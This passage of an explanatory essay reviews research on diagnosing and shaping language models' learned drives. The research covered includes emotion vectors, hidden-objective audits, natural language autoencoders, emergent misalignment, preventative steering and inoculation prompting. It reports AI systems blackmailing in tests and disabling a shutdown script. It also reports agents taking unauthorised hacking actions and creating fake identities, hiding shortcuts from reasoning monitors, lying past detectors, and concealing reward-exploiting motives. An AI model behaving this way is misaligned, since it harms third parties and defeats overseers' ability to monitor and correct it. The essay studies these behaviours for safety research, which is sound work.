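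Researchers dispute what these vectors represent. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated part of the procedure with static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers whatever the context. Averaging the vectors of all the words in a story identified the right emotion out of twelve in 41–51% of cases, compared with 8.3% for guessing. This worked on new topics, and even when the stories were not allowed to name the emotion. Being able to read emotions from a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model has a concept of emotion, since much the same readings can be made from a simple table of word associations.

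The critique used different stories because Anthropic had not released the originals, and it does not challenge the steering results, which matter more for control. If a vector reliably changes the rate of blackmail, a developer can use it whether it represents desperation or a cluster of words associated with desperation. The interpretation matters when the developer wants to predict the vector's other effects. The cases of calm but dishonest reasoning suggest that the vector does more than make the text sound emotional.

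Desperation is not itself a motive, however, because a motive lasts across many situations. The researchers found that the emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the text at that moment, including other characters' emotions. In the blackmail test, the motive would be something like avoiding replacement, and desperation affects how far the model goes to achieve this. Reducing desperation may leave the motive just as strong. The edit in the maze network had a similar limitation, since it changed where the mouse went but apparently not its tendency to seek cheese.

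Anthropic suggests monitoring the vectors and examining a model's output more closely when desperation rises. It also suggests adding more examples of people coping well under pressure to the early training text, since the model seems to inherit these representations from that stage. It warns against training a model not to express emotion, because the model might learn to conceal the representations while they remained active. Unlearning often failed in a similar way, because it blocked the output but left the knowledge in the model.

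### Finding a motive that someone has planted

In these cases, nobody knows the model's true motive, so nobody can check whether the diagnosis is right. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Other researchers who had not been told what the flaw was then tried to find it.

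Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) later used a version of the same model in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and describe how it acquired its motive. Reward models are programs that imitate human raters and score a chatbot's answers during training. The organism, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, seeks high scores from them even when this means giving worse answers. Its training had two stages.

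1. The model read a large body of text that included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. According to the study, all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences when answering users, and to conceal that it was doing so.

An auditor who notices chocolate in an omelette recipe has found only a symptom. To win the game, the auditor has to discover that the model does all these things from a single motive, to exploit what it believes about reward models. As with flattery, removing that motive could do more than correcting its symptoms one by one.

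Three of the four teams in the original exercise found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts that led the model to reveal it. The team that failed could only converse with the model, without access to its weights or training data. This seems to favour looking inside the model, but Nanda and colleagues, who admire the study, point out that the data included a small number of obviously suspicious documents. Some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate search for those documents, and it is unclear whether that would work on a motive that nobody had planted.

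Later experiments by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, which replaced the human teams with AI agents, supported this worry. Agents given a sparse autoencoder trained on the organism's own data could succeed, but agents given one trained on a corpus without the fictional documents failed. The features may have helped mainly by leading agents to text that revealed the motive. An unwanted motive in a real model might come from very rare data, or from no particular documents at all, and searching for such text would then be little help.

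In Shone and Dunlap's audit of 58 models, Claude identified planted quirks more often when it could read neurons. The audit tested a wider range of flaws, but most were single habits of behaviour, which are easier to identify than a common motive behind dozens of habits.

### Translating activations into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the natural language autoencoder, a tool that might reveal a model's motive without access to the training data. It describes an activation in ordinary English and consists of two copies of the model under study.

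1. The verbaliser receives one activation, h, in place of a word in its prompt, and writes a few short passages describing it.
2. The reconstructor reads only this description and produces a list of numbers, ĥ, that should match the original activation.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h.

The researchers measured success by the fraction of variance explained,

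1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6–0.8.

This training does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both on summaries written by another Claude model. They also tested rewording the descriptions and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, when they would have made them much worse if the exact wording carried a hidden message.

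Anthropic used the tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples in the data. This shows how a diagnosis can lead to a remedy, which here is to correct the data rather than edit the model.

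Another case looked more like a bad motive. Testers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had disagreed. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. References to deception appeared only at the word where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate trace of the model's circuits confirmed that it had used its earlier answer.

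The descriptions also revealed evaluation awareness that the model did not express. In one run of the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and gave no sign of suspicion, but a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of such awareness in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and below 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

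Since nobody can observe what a model believes, the researchers checked whether these measurements changed when they should. Steering towards evaluation awareness increased them on all six tests tried, and steering away reduced them. Making prompts more realistic lowered the measurements or left them unchanged on all eleven tests where the researchers tried it. The percentages don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested, because the researchers sampled 50 points in each response and counted the response if any one of them showed awareness. In the blackmail test, this approach detected less awareness than the model openly expressed.

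### How often the translations are wrong

The tool's main weakness is that it makes things up. When Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet about a rabbit, the verbaliser's output quoted a line about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the verbaliser's claims about its input. The rate of false claims was substantial and hardly changed during training. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby words were more likely to be true.

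These checks work because anyone can compare a claim about the input with the input itself. A claim about the model's reasoning can't be checked this way, and the verbaliser, as a capable language model, could generate a motive that is merely plausible. The researchers therefore treat the descriptions as hypotheses and look for independent support, as they did by searching the training data and tracing the circuit. The verbaliser also produces several hundred tokens (words or word-fragments) for each activation, which makes it impractical to apply to every part of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

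Because the motive was planted, the researchers could measure how well the tool helped uncover it. In 12–15% of attempts, an AI auditor using the tool discovered why the model behaved oddly, without seeing the training data. Without the tool, the auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found descriptions that linked this to known biases of reward models. The tool helped the auditor find the reason the odd behaviours had in common, but did not help it find more of those behaviours.

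This is progress on a hard problem, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time, even though the researchers had trained the autoencoder on a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the idea of reward models, which explained them. Someone investigating an unknown motive would not know which layer to choose.

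The same tool can also change what a model does. In a toy experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the descriptions of its activations, replaced statements that even numbers were rewarded with statements that they were penalised, and had the reconstructor turn both versions back into activations. Subtracting one from the other gave a direction, Δ, which they added at a single point in the instructions:

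h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖.

The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than with a random vector. This supports the diagnosis that the reward had influenced its choice. But the edit changed the model's information about what would be rewarded, and presumably left its interest in reward intact. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

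### When the target was real

Behavioural experiments sometimes identify a motive without any of these tools. Nanda and colleagues describe an investigation in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved mathematics problems in a simulated computer terminal. The instructions warned that the system would shut down before the model could finish, and the model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like a drive for self-preservation. When the researchers read its written reasoning, they found that the model was confused by two incompatible instructions, one to finish the problems and one to allow the shutdown. After they added a sentence saying that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

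A much more serious incident in July 2026 was harder to explain. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), they included trying to insert malicious code into an open-source project and creating fake identities to deceive people. The testers had deliberately provided internet access and turned off the usual cybersecurity safeguards.

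The diagnosis depends largely on what the model believed. In August 2026, the institute was not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", or how far it thought the scenario was fictional. Sonnet 4.5 had seemed to behave better when it recognised a test. Here the same belief could have made behaviour worse, because attacking an imaginary programmer harms nobody. This is plausible because Anthropic had disclosed three other incidents in which Claude gained access to real systems after being told it was in a simulation without internet access. According to Anthropic's assessment, somebody had misconfigured the test environment, so the connection was real.

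Clarifying the instructions settled the question for Gemini, but it would be a weaker test here because Mythos 5 might not believe what it was told. Researchers could instead rerun the scenario in a sealed environment while suppressing the model's representation of being in a simulation, much as they suppressed evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5. If the attacks became less common, the belief would be part of the cause. Otherwise, a drive to complete the task at other people's expense would become a more likely explanation, provided the suppression had really removed the belief.

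Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced a detailed analysis of both sets of incidents at the end of August. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the company also paused some external cybersecurity tests and tightened containment and monitoring. Such measures limit what a model can do whatever its motive, so they are useful while that motive is uncertain.

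Newer models behave better. eWeek reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. But if Mythos 5.1, like Sonnet 5, recognises tests more often than its predecessors, some of the improvement may come from that recognition, as with Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The 30% figure could then understate how often the model would take such actions against a target it believed was real.

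## Can knowledge of the mechanism shape which drives training produces?

Suppressing a motive in a finished model leaves whatever produced it in place. Developers might do better to intervene during training, while the model's drives are still forming. But the same training examples can produce different drives. Researchers rewarded the maze-solving network only for reaching the cheese, yet it also learned to head for the corner. If researchers could tell which drive a network was about to learn, they might be able to choose a better one.

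### Bad code, bad character

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behaviour that follows training on narrow bad examples. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as a computer security class, so the code alone apparently did not cause it. The model seems to have learned what sort of assistant would slip flawed code to a user who had not asked for it.

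*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. GPT-4o trained on incorrect car advice answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect, even though the model received only a score for each answer and had no bad examples to copy. Wang and colleagues concluded that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

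A model trained on examples of bad car advice can lower its loss in at least two ways. It can learn to give bad advice about cars, or it can become the kind of character who gives bad advice. According to research cited in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025), the second, broader solution takes smaller changes to the weights and is more stable.

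### The toxic persona

Wang and colleagues looked for this character inside GPT-4o by comparing the model before and after the bad training.

1. They ran both versions on 44 test questions and used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 2.1 million features.
2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They steered the original model along each of these and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
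4. They checked that subtracting the same features made the badly trained models behave better, and read the texts that activated each feature most.

The strongest of the ten features, named the "toxic persona" feature, was active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to make a chatbot play an unrestrained persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm and had different effects. For example, one of them increased factual errors, while the toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors.

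Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from the text it first trains on. A villain or a sarcastic adviser would give bad car advice, so strengthening that character helps the model fit the bad examples, but it also strengthens the character's other traits. Some researchers have since developed this idea into a general theory that training selects a persona.

Later studies mostly support the explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature could make as many as 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned, or bring a misaligned model almost back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment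 Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted the relevant directions before any misaligning training, which is better evidence that the persona was already there than finding it in a misaligned model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's activations before the harmful training to partly predict which test questions it would later answer badly.

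This is a much better understanding of a learned disposition than anyone had of the flattering or blackmailing models, and it could help developers detect misalignment earlier. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, and the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad. Misalignment did not appear in their tests until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A developer who monitored the feature would have had a warning that ordinary testing did not give. But the researchers point out that this was an easy case, because they already knew what the bad behaviour was, could produce it at will, and had the model from just before a short round of training to compare against.

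Repairing the model did not require this knowledge. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps, or about 120 examples by their count, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than training on secure code did. They suspect that examples from another subject mainly suppress the generalisation and do less to reverse what the model first learned from the insecure code.

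### Adding the trait to keep the model from learning it

A developer who knows which persona a dataset will strengthen can try to prevent the change. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed a method they call preventative steering. As in ordinary steering, they compute a vector for a trait, in this case an unwanted one such as evil, sycophancy (flattery) or a tendency to make things up. They add this vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning and stop adding it after training.

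It seems perverse to push a model towards evil in order to keep it good, but simple arithmetic shows why it can work. Suppose the bad examples are easiest to fit when the activations read 5 along the "evil" direction, and the model starts at 0. During training,

reading = w + α,

where w is the part that the model's own weights supply and α is the amount that the developer adds. Training pushes the total towards 5, so it pushes w towards 5 − α. Once the developer stops adding the vector, only w remains.

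- With α = 0, which is ordinary training, w ends at 5 and the model has learned the trait.
- With α = 5, the examples already fit, so nothing pushes w away from 0.
- With α = 7, training has to compensate for the excess, and w ends at −2.
- With α = −3, which is what a developer would naturally try, w ends at 8 and the model is worse than if the developer had done nothing.

Real networks are more complicated than this sum, but it helps reconcile two explanations in the literature. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training chatbots, says that the added vector means the model doesn't need to change, as when α = 5. Kaczér and colleagues say that it forces the weights to move away from the trait, as when α = 7.

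In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025), the hallucination vector was more useful during training than afterwards. Chen and Arditi taught a model with 7 billion weights 1,000 facts about events after its original training. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from 6% to 93%, but it also made the model more likely to make things up, presumably because new facts are hard for it to distinguish from fabrications. Subtracting the vector from the finished model brought fabrication back to its original level, but accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%. Preventative steering, which applies the vector during training, reduced fabrication by the same amount and left accuracy at 79%. It also had almost no effect on scores on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, whereas steering the finished model lowered them considerably.

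A vector might also disturb a model's refusal of dangerous requests, as well as its general knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested this by applying the method to three models with a vector labelled "hallucination". Fine-tuning on examples of invented answers had made the models much more willing to comply with such requests. With strong preventative steering, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark fell from 61.0% to 22.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 72.3% to 4.4% on Qwen2.5-7B. The vector had far less effect on hallucination, its intended target, and the rate of invented answers stayed at 70% or more on every model.

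The results for sycophancy were worse. On Llama, steering cut flattery to 27.9%, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. On a larger Qwen model, flattery remained at 76.4% after steering. One safety benchmark did not change, another improved, and on a third the rate of unsafe compliance rose from 42% to 59%. Tang and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the smaller changes may be noise. They also steered at one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered at all of them, which may explain why the method suppressed its targets so much less here. Still, the problem of overlapping directions persists even when the intervention is moved into training.

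### Blocking a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted direction during training where preventative steering adds it. If v is a direction of length 1 that stands for the concept, the program replaces the activations h at each step with

h − (h·v)v,

so that the reading along v is always zero. The model then has to fit the examples without using the concept. The researchers choose the directions by interpreting sparse-autoencoder features or the main differences between a model before and after ordinary fine-tuning. They reported about a tenfold reduction in emergent misalignment with no loss on the training task, and they did not have to change any of the training data.

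Nobody fully knows why removing a direction during training works. Removing it changes the activations, which may work like preventative steering if the change happens to push the model towards the bad persona. It also stops the training signal from passing through that direction. The method's developers later tested these effects separately on two models. Changing the activations alone worked nearly as well as the full method on one model and did nothing on the other, where blocking only the training signal recovered most of the benefit. It is still unclear what determines which effect matters, and a developer would want to know this before relying on the method for a new model. Blocking the signal also requires knowing in advance which directions training will change, while preventative steering might work with any vector that produces a similar trait.

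### Goodfire's proposal

Goodfire, a company that develops and applies interpretability tools, wants to go much further. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, it proposes to inspect what each training example would teach a model and then let the model learn only part of it. This is the company's own account of its plans.

Goodfire gives the example of a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on such texts improves the model's arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate. Goodfire takes the gradient, which describes how the loss would respond to small changes in the activations, and measures how far it points along each sparse-autoencoder feature. The features are labeled, so a developer can see that the text would strengthen "pirate speech" along with mathematics and, less obviously, a habit of starting sentences with "So". The developer could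 then say in plain words which of these to discard. Eventually another language model might choose, using a written statement of the values the trained model should have.

Goodfire says that deleting the pirate direction from the gradient eventually fails to stop a model from learning pirate speech, because if the training data favours such speech, the model learns another way to represent it. The company's principle is therefore to avoid working against the training process. The ablation experiments partly conflict with this, since blocking the training signal worked on one model, though the short fine-tuning runs may have given that model too little time to learn another representation. Goodfire says that better algorithms exist but does not describe one for the pirate example, and it acknowledges that its present techniques shape only fairly simple behaviours. It also expects the meaning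 of a model's features to drift during training, which would make their labels inaccurate.

### Telling the model to misbehave

Inoculation prompting applies the logic of preventative steering without looking inside the model. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leaves it out when the model is deployed. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad answers, producing them requires less change to the model's character. The security class in the original experiments worked in much the same way.

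In a small experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues rewarded a model for answers that were both playful and brief, although they wanted only the playfulness. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as it did without that request, but learned almost none of the brevity. In some other combinations of traits the method overshot, as preventative steering does in the arithmetic when α is too large.

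The developer still has to guess which trait the data will teach and find a prompt that brings it out. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts work better the more strongly they produce the trait before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for harmful behaviour often produced little of it, probably because the models refused. The researchers tried ten rewordings, and the best told the model to "play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor".

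The larger worry is that the trait is only dormant. Tan and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models inoculated against the effects of insecure code behaved well under ordinary instructions. But the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back, and prompts that mentioned writing code, even "You write secure code", did so to some degree. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which GPT-4.1 was trained on data that leads it to identify as Hitler. An inoculation prompt about playing an unexpected character prevented this in nine of ten runs when the model had no special instructions. In one test with a contextual trigger, however, the inoculated models were misaligned nearly 100% of the time, compared with 31% for models without inoculation. Another inoculation prompt gave quite different results, so the researchers treat these figures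 as an illustration of what can happen. Unlearning often leaves traits dormant in much the same way.

### Which methods did better?

Kaczér and colleagues ran the most useful direct comparison. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of subtly harmful examples, covering code, law, medicine and security, and tried several ways to keep the damage from spreading. The methods included preventative steering, inoculation prompting, and a penalty on any change in the model's predictions. They also tried mixing in a small amount of good data, equal to 5% of the original, which they selected with

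score = (loss of misaligned models − loss of the aligned model) / (loss of the aligned model + a small constant).

A high score means a misaligned model would be unlikely to give the good answer, so training on that answer should counteract the bad persona. The researchers also removed refusals, because too many made the model incoherent. This method requires deliberately misaligned models for comparison, but no knowledge of their internals.

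In the table below, the first two columns of figures are averages across the four datasets. The middle column shows how often the model gave harmful answers in the subject it was trained on. A high figure there means the method did not interfere with learning the narrow task. The last column comes from a separate experiment that used reinforcement learning to teach a smaller model to solve mathematics problems.

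| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the trained subject | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.8% | 35.7% | 90.7% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 38.3–66.0% |
| Selected good data | 1.0% | 36.3% | 91.3% (random selection) |
| Penalty on any change | 1.6% | 19.2% | 87.7% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 91.0% |

Preventative steering was slightly better than the other methods at stopping the misalignment from spreading, and the model trained with it gave more coherent answers than the one trained with added data. But it also suppressed some of the narrow learning, and it worked very badly with reinforcement learning. The smaller model solved 66.3% of the problems before any training, and training with the "evil" vector added either left that score unchanged or lowered it. In reinforcement learning a model learns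 from its own attempts, and the vector presumably spoils those attempts. The penalty on change prevented the model from learning arithmetic in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings, because that required it to behave too differently from before.

Inoculation prompting did poorly here, although the researchers found it effective on a model with 32 billion weights. They judged the selected data best overall. Most scores come from single runs, and concept ablation was not tested. Still, the comparison suggests that knowing which direction to push on gives developers roughly as much protection as 5% of well-chosen data, with more side effects.

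### Teaching reasons

The largest published success in changing a frontier model's dispositions also came from data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic stopped newer Claude models from choosing blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in simulated dilemmas.

The researchers considered three possible causes of the misbehaviour: training might have rewarded it by accident, other training might have generalised badly, or safety training might have left a gap. They concluded that the gap was mostly responsible. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, so when the model acted on its own with software tools, it relied on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the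 AI a name other than Claude.

Training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an assistant does the right thing reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the training answers so that the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, though the actions were just as good in both sets. Enlarging the rewritten dataset to about 85 million tokens lowered the rate to about 1%.

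A different dataset, in which the *user* faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, matched this with only 3 million tokens. These conversations look little like the tests, so the improvement is less likely to be a narrow habit. The model trained on them also scored best on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The most important step in preparing the data was having Claude revise each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have. Without that step, misbehaviour stayed at 19%. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not involve blackmail. The benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

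Of all the methods here, this comes closest to installing a drive, and it did so without editing activations. It did rely on a different kind of understanding, an account of how training had produced the behaviour. That account resembles the persona explanation, but the researchers tested it by changing the training and watching what the model did. They say they cannot fully explain why several of their techniques work, which limits their ability to predict how the techniques will behave in new settings. They also did not compare them with preventative steering or concept ablation, so nobody knows whether those methods would have added anything. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail tests, but that does not guarantee the same behaviour outside them. Suppressing evaluation awareness had little effect on the model's behaviour, which is some reassurance.

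### Training against a signal one wants to read

Penalising a model whenever interpretability reveals a bad motive could teach the model to hide the motive. Google demonstrated this by accident with the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty meant for shortcuts, such as passing a test without solving the problem, was mistakenly reaching the model's reasoning as well.

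Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), records a 61% fall in openly discussed shortcuts over a small training run. Judging by the reasoning alone, the model seemed to be improving. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model kept discussing its shortcuts about as often as before. At the end of the first run, the reasoning was still informative, since it mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts, but it had become less reliable and would probably have kept getting worse.

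*CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports a similar, earlier result from OpenAI, which deliberately rewarded models for reasoning that passed a monitor. Light training pressure produced better-behaved agents. Under more pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in their reasoning.

Probes of activations might be more robust, because a model can leave a thought out of its writing more easily than it can do without the thought. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They trained a simple lie detector on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and used it to help label 65,000 pairs of honest and deceptive answers. The reward was 1 for an honest answer, −1 for a detected lie and 2 for an undetected lie. Lying undetected was therefore the best strategy, as it might be for a chatbot whose human raters prefer pleasant falsehoods.

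Some of the trained models did exactly that, and lied in more than 85% of their answers. Others became honest. Three conditions made the difference:

- **The detector's accuracy.** If it caught a high enough share of lies, honesty paid better.
- **The freedom to explore.** Models that generated their own answers during training could stumble on lies that the detector missed. Models that learned from a fixed set of answers lied less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors.
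- **A penalty for drifting from the original model.** A strong enough penalty kept the model close to its honest starting point.

The detector always read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as that copy processed the new model's answers. The models that lied without being detected had therefore learned to write lies that the detector missed, not to hide signs of lying in their own activations. This was possible partly because the detector relied to some extent on how an answer was phrased.

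Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) had better results with a similar arrangement in *Features as Rewards*. They used probes to find doubtful claims in the answers of Gemma-3-12B and trained the model to retract or correct them, using other probes to score each correction. The probes again ran on a frozen copy of the model. The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, at about a ninetieth of the cost of having a stronger model with web search check each correction. But the method changed the model's disposition only modestly, since just 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model itself becoming less prone to inventing claims. The rest came from probes that continued to flag claims while the model was in use, and from the corrections that followed.

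Goodfire reports that the approach kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and that the probe could still detect false claims when applied to the trained model's own activations. If so, training against a probe does not always ruin it. But Cundy and Gleave gave the model extra reward for an undetected lie, while Goodfire's model gained nothing in particular from an undetected fabrication. In a capable system, developers would worry most about pressure to deceive, and the evidence on that is less reassuring.

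The issue affects Amodei's plan for an "MRI for AI", which depends on training not having taught the model to pass the scan. Goodfire suggests using quick tools such as sparse autoencoders during training and keeping slower, more powerful ones for a final examination. The company concedes that this is hypothetical, and that the tools may rely on the same assumptions about how models represent things, in which case problems undetected by one tool might also be undetected by the others. Similarly, if a developer has used the "evil" vector to shape a model through preventative steering, a low reading along that vector afterwards is poor evidence that the model is good.

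## Do learned drives reduce to governing principles, and does control need them to?

Developers have so far controlled drives case by case, with a vector for one trait and a dataset for another, and they usually learn how far a fix carries only by testing it. An engineer who knows the law of gravity doesn't have to test every cannonball. If learned drives followed similarly compact principles, developers could work out what a model would pursue in situations that nobody has tried. Some researchers doubt that such principles exist, and their doubts can be assembled into an argument against reliable control:

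1. Training may leave a network with drives that have no description much shorter than the network itself.
2. Without a short description, nobody can predict how those drives will affect behaviour in new situations.
3. Without such predictions, control over the drives is unreliable.

The researchers whose claims feed into this argument mostly don't accept all of it, and each step can fail on its own.

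### What a short description is

Suppose that whether a chatbot flatters someone depends on 20 yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether the user wrote the poem being discussed, sounds upset or asked for honest criticism. These can combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. If the model has learned an unrelated response to each combination, the only full description of when it flatters is a table with an entry for every combination. A researcher who tests 10,000 combinations learns nothing about the other 1,038,576.

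Now suppose that the model flatters whenever

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ > t,

where each x is 1 if the circumstance holds and 0 if it doesn't, each w is the weight of that circumstance, and t is a threshold. This rule settles every entry in the table with 20 weights and a threshold. A researcher could estimate those 21 numbers from a modest number of tests and predict the rest.

Most possible tables have no such rule. Each entry is one bit, and there are far fewer short descriptions than long tables, so fewer than one table in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits. But training doesn't pick tables at random. A model that performs well in situations that weren't in its training must have learned some regularity, because unrelated entries provide no information about missing ones. A useful network therefore can't be a pure table, though its regularities might still need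 a long description.

In a middle case, a short rule is nearly right. A rule that is correct for 99% of the combinations gets about 10,486 of them wrong. These exceptions hardly matter if the model is only overpraising limericks, but they matter a lot if it conceals a dangerous mistake in some of them.

### Simple learning, complicated results

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that trained networks are hard to describe briefly. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can understand every line. After training, the network consists of millions of weights, and nobody feels they understand how it tells a cat from a dog.

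Lillicrap and Kording compare noughts and crosses with Go. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go, and any small set leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. Lillicrap and Kording expect systems with broad abilities to be even harder to compress, because most of what such systems learn comes from a world full of arbitrary detail. No principle would let anyone derive, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. Researchers who tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not understand the smaller networks either.

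This is a strong argument about knowledge, but a system's drives can be simple even when its knowledge is complex. A chess program may need millions of numbers to judge a position, yet "checkmate the opponent" sums up its goal. Similarly, a chatbot could have incompressible knowledge about its users and a simple tendency to please them. However, "please the user" is short only because it refers to a complicated concept. Two models might both fit the phrase but have different concepts of pleasing, and so behave differently in unusual cases. A drive may therefore have a short description in terms of the model's own concepts but a very long one without them.

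Soares (2023), in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, also expects drives to be messy. Soares thinks AI systems will come to value an odd assortment of things that happened to go along with reward in training, much as evolution favoured reproduction but left people with complicated tastes in food, such as liking ice cream only when it is frozen. Soares expects a detailed understanding of current models to reveal "an incredible mess" of coincidences and hacks.

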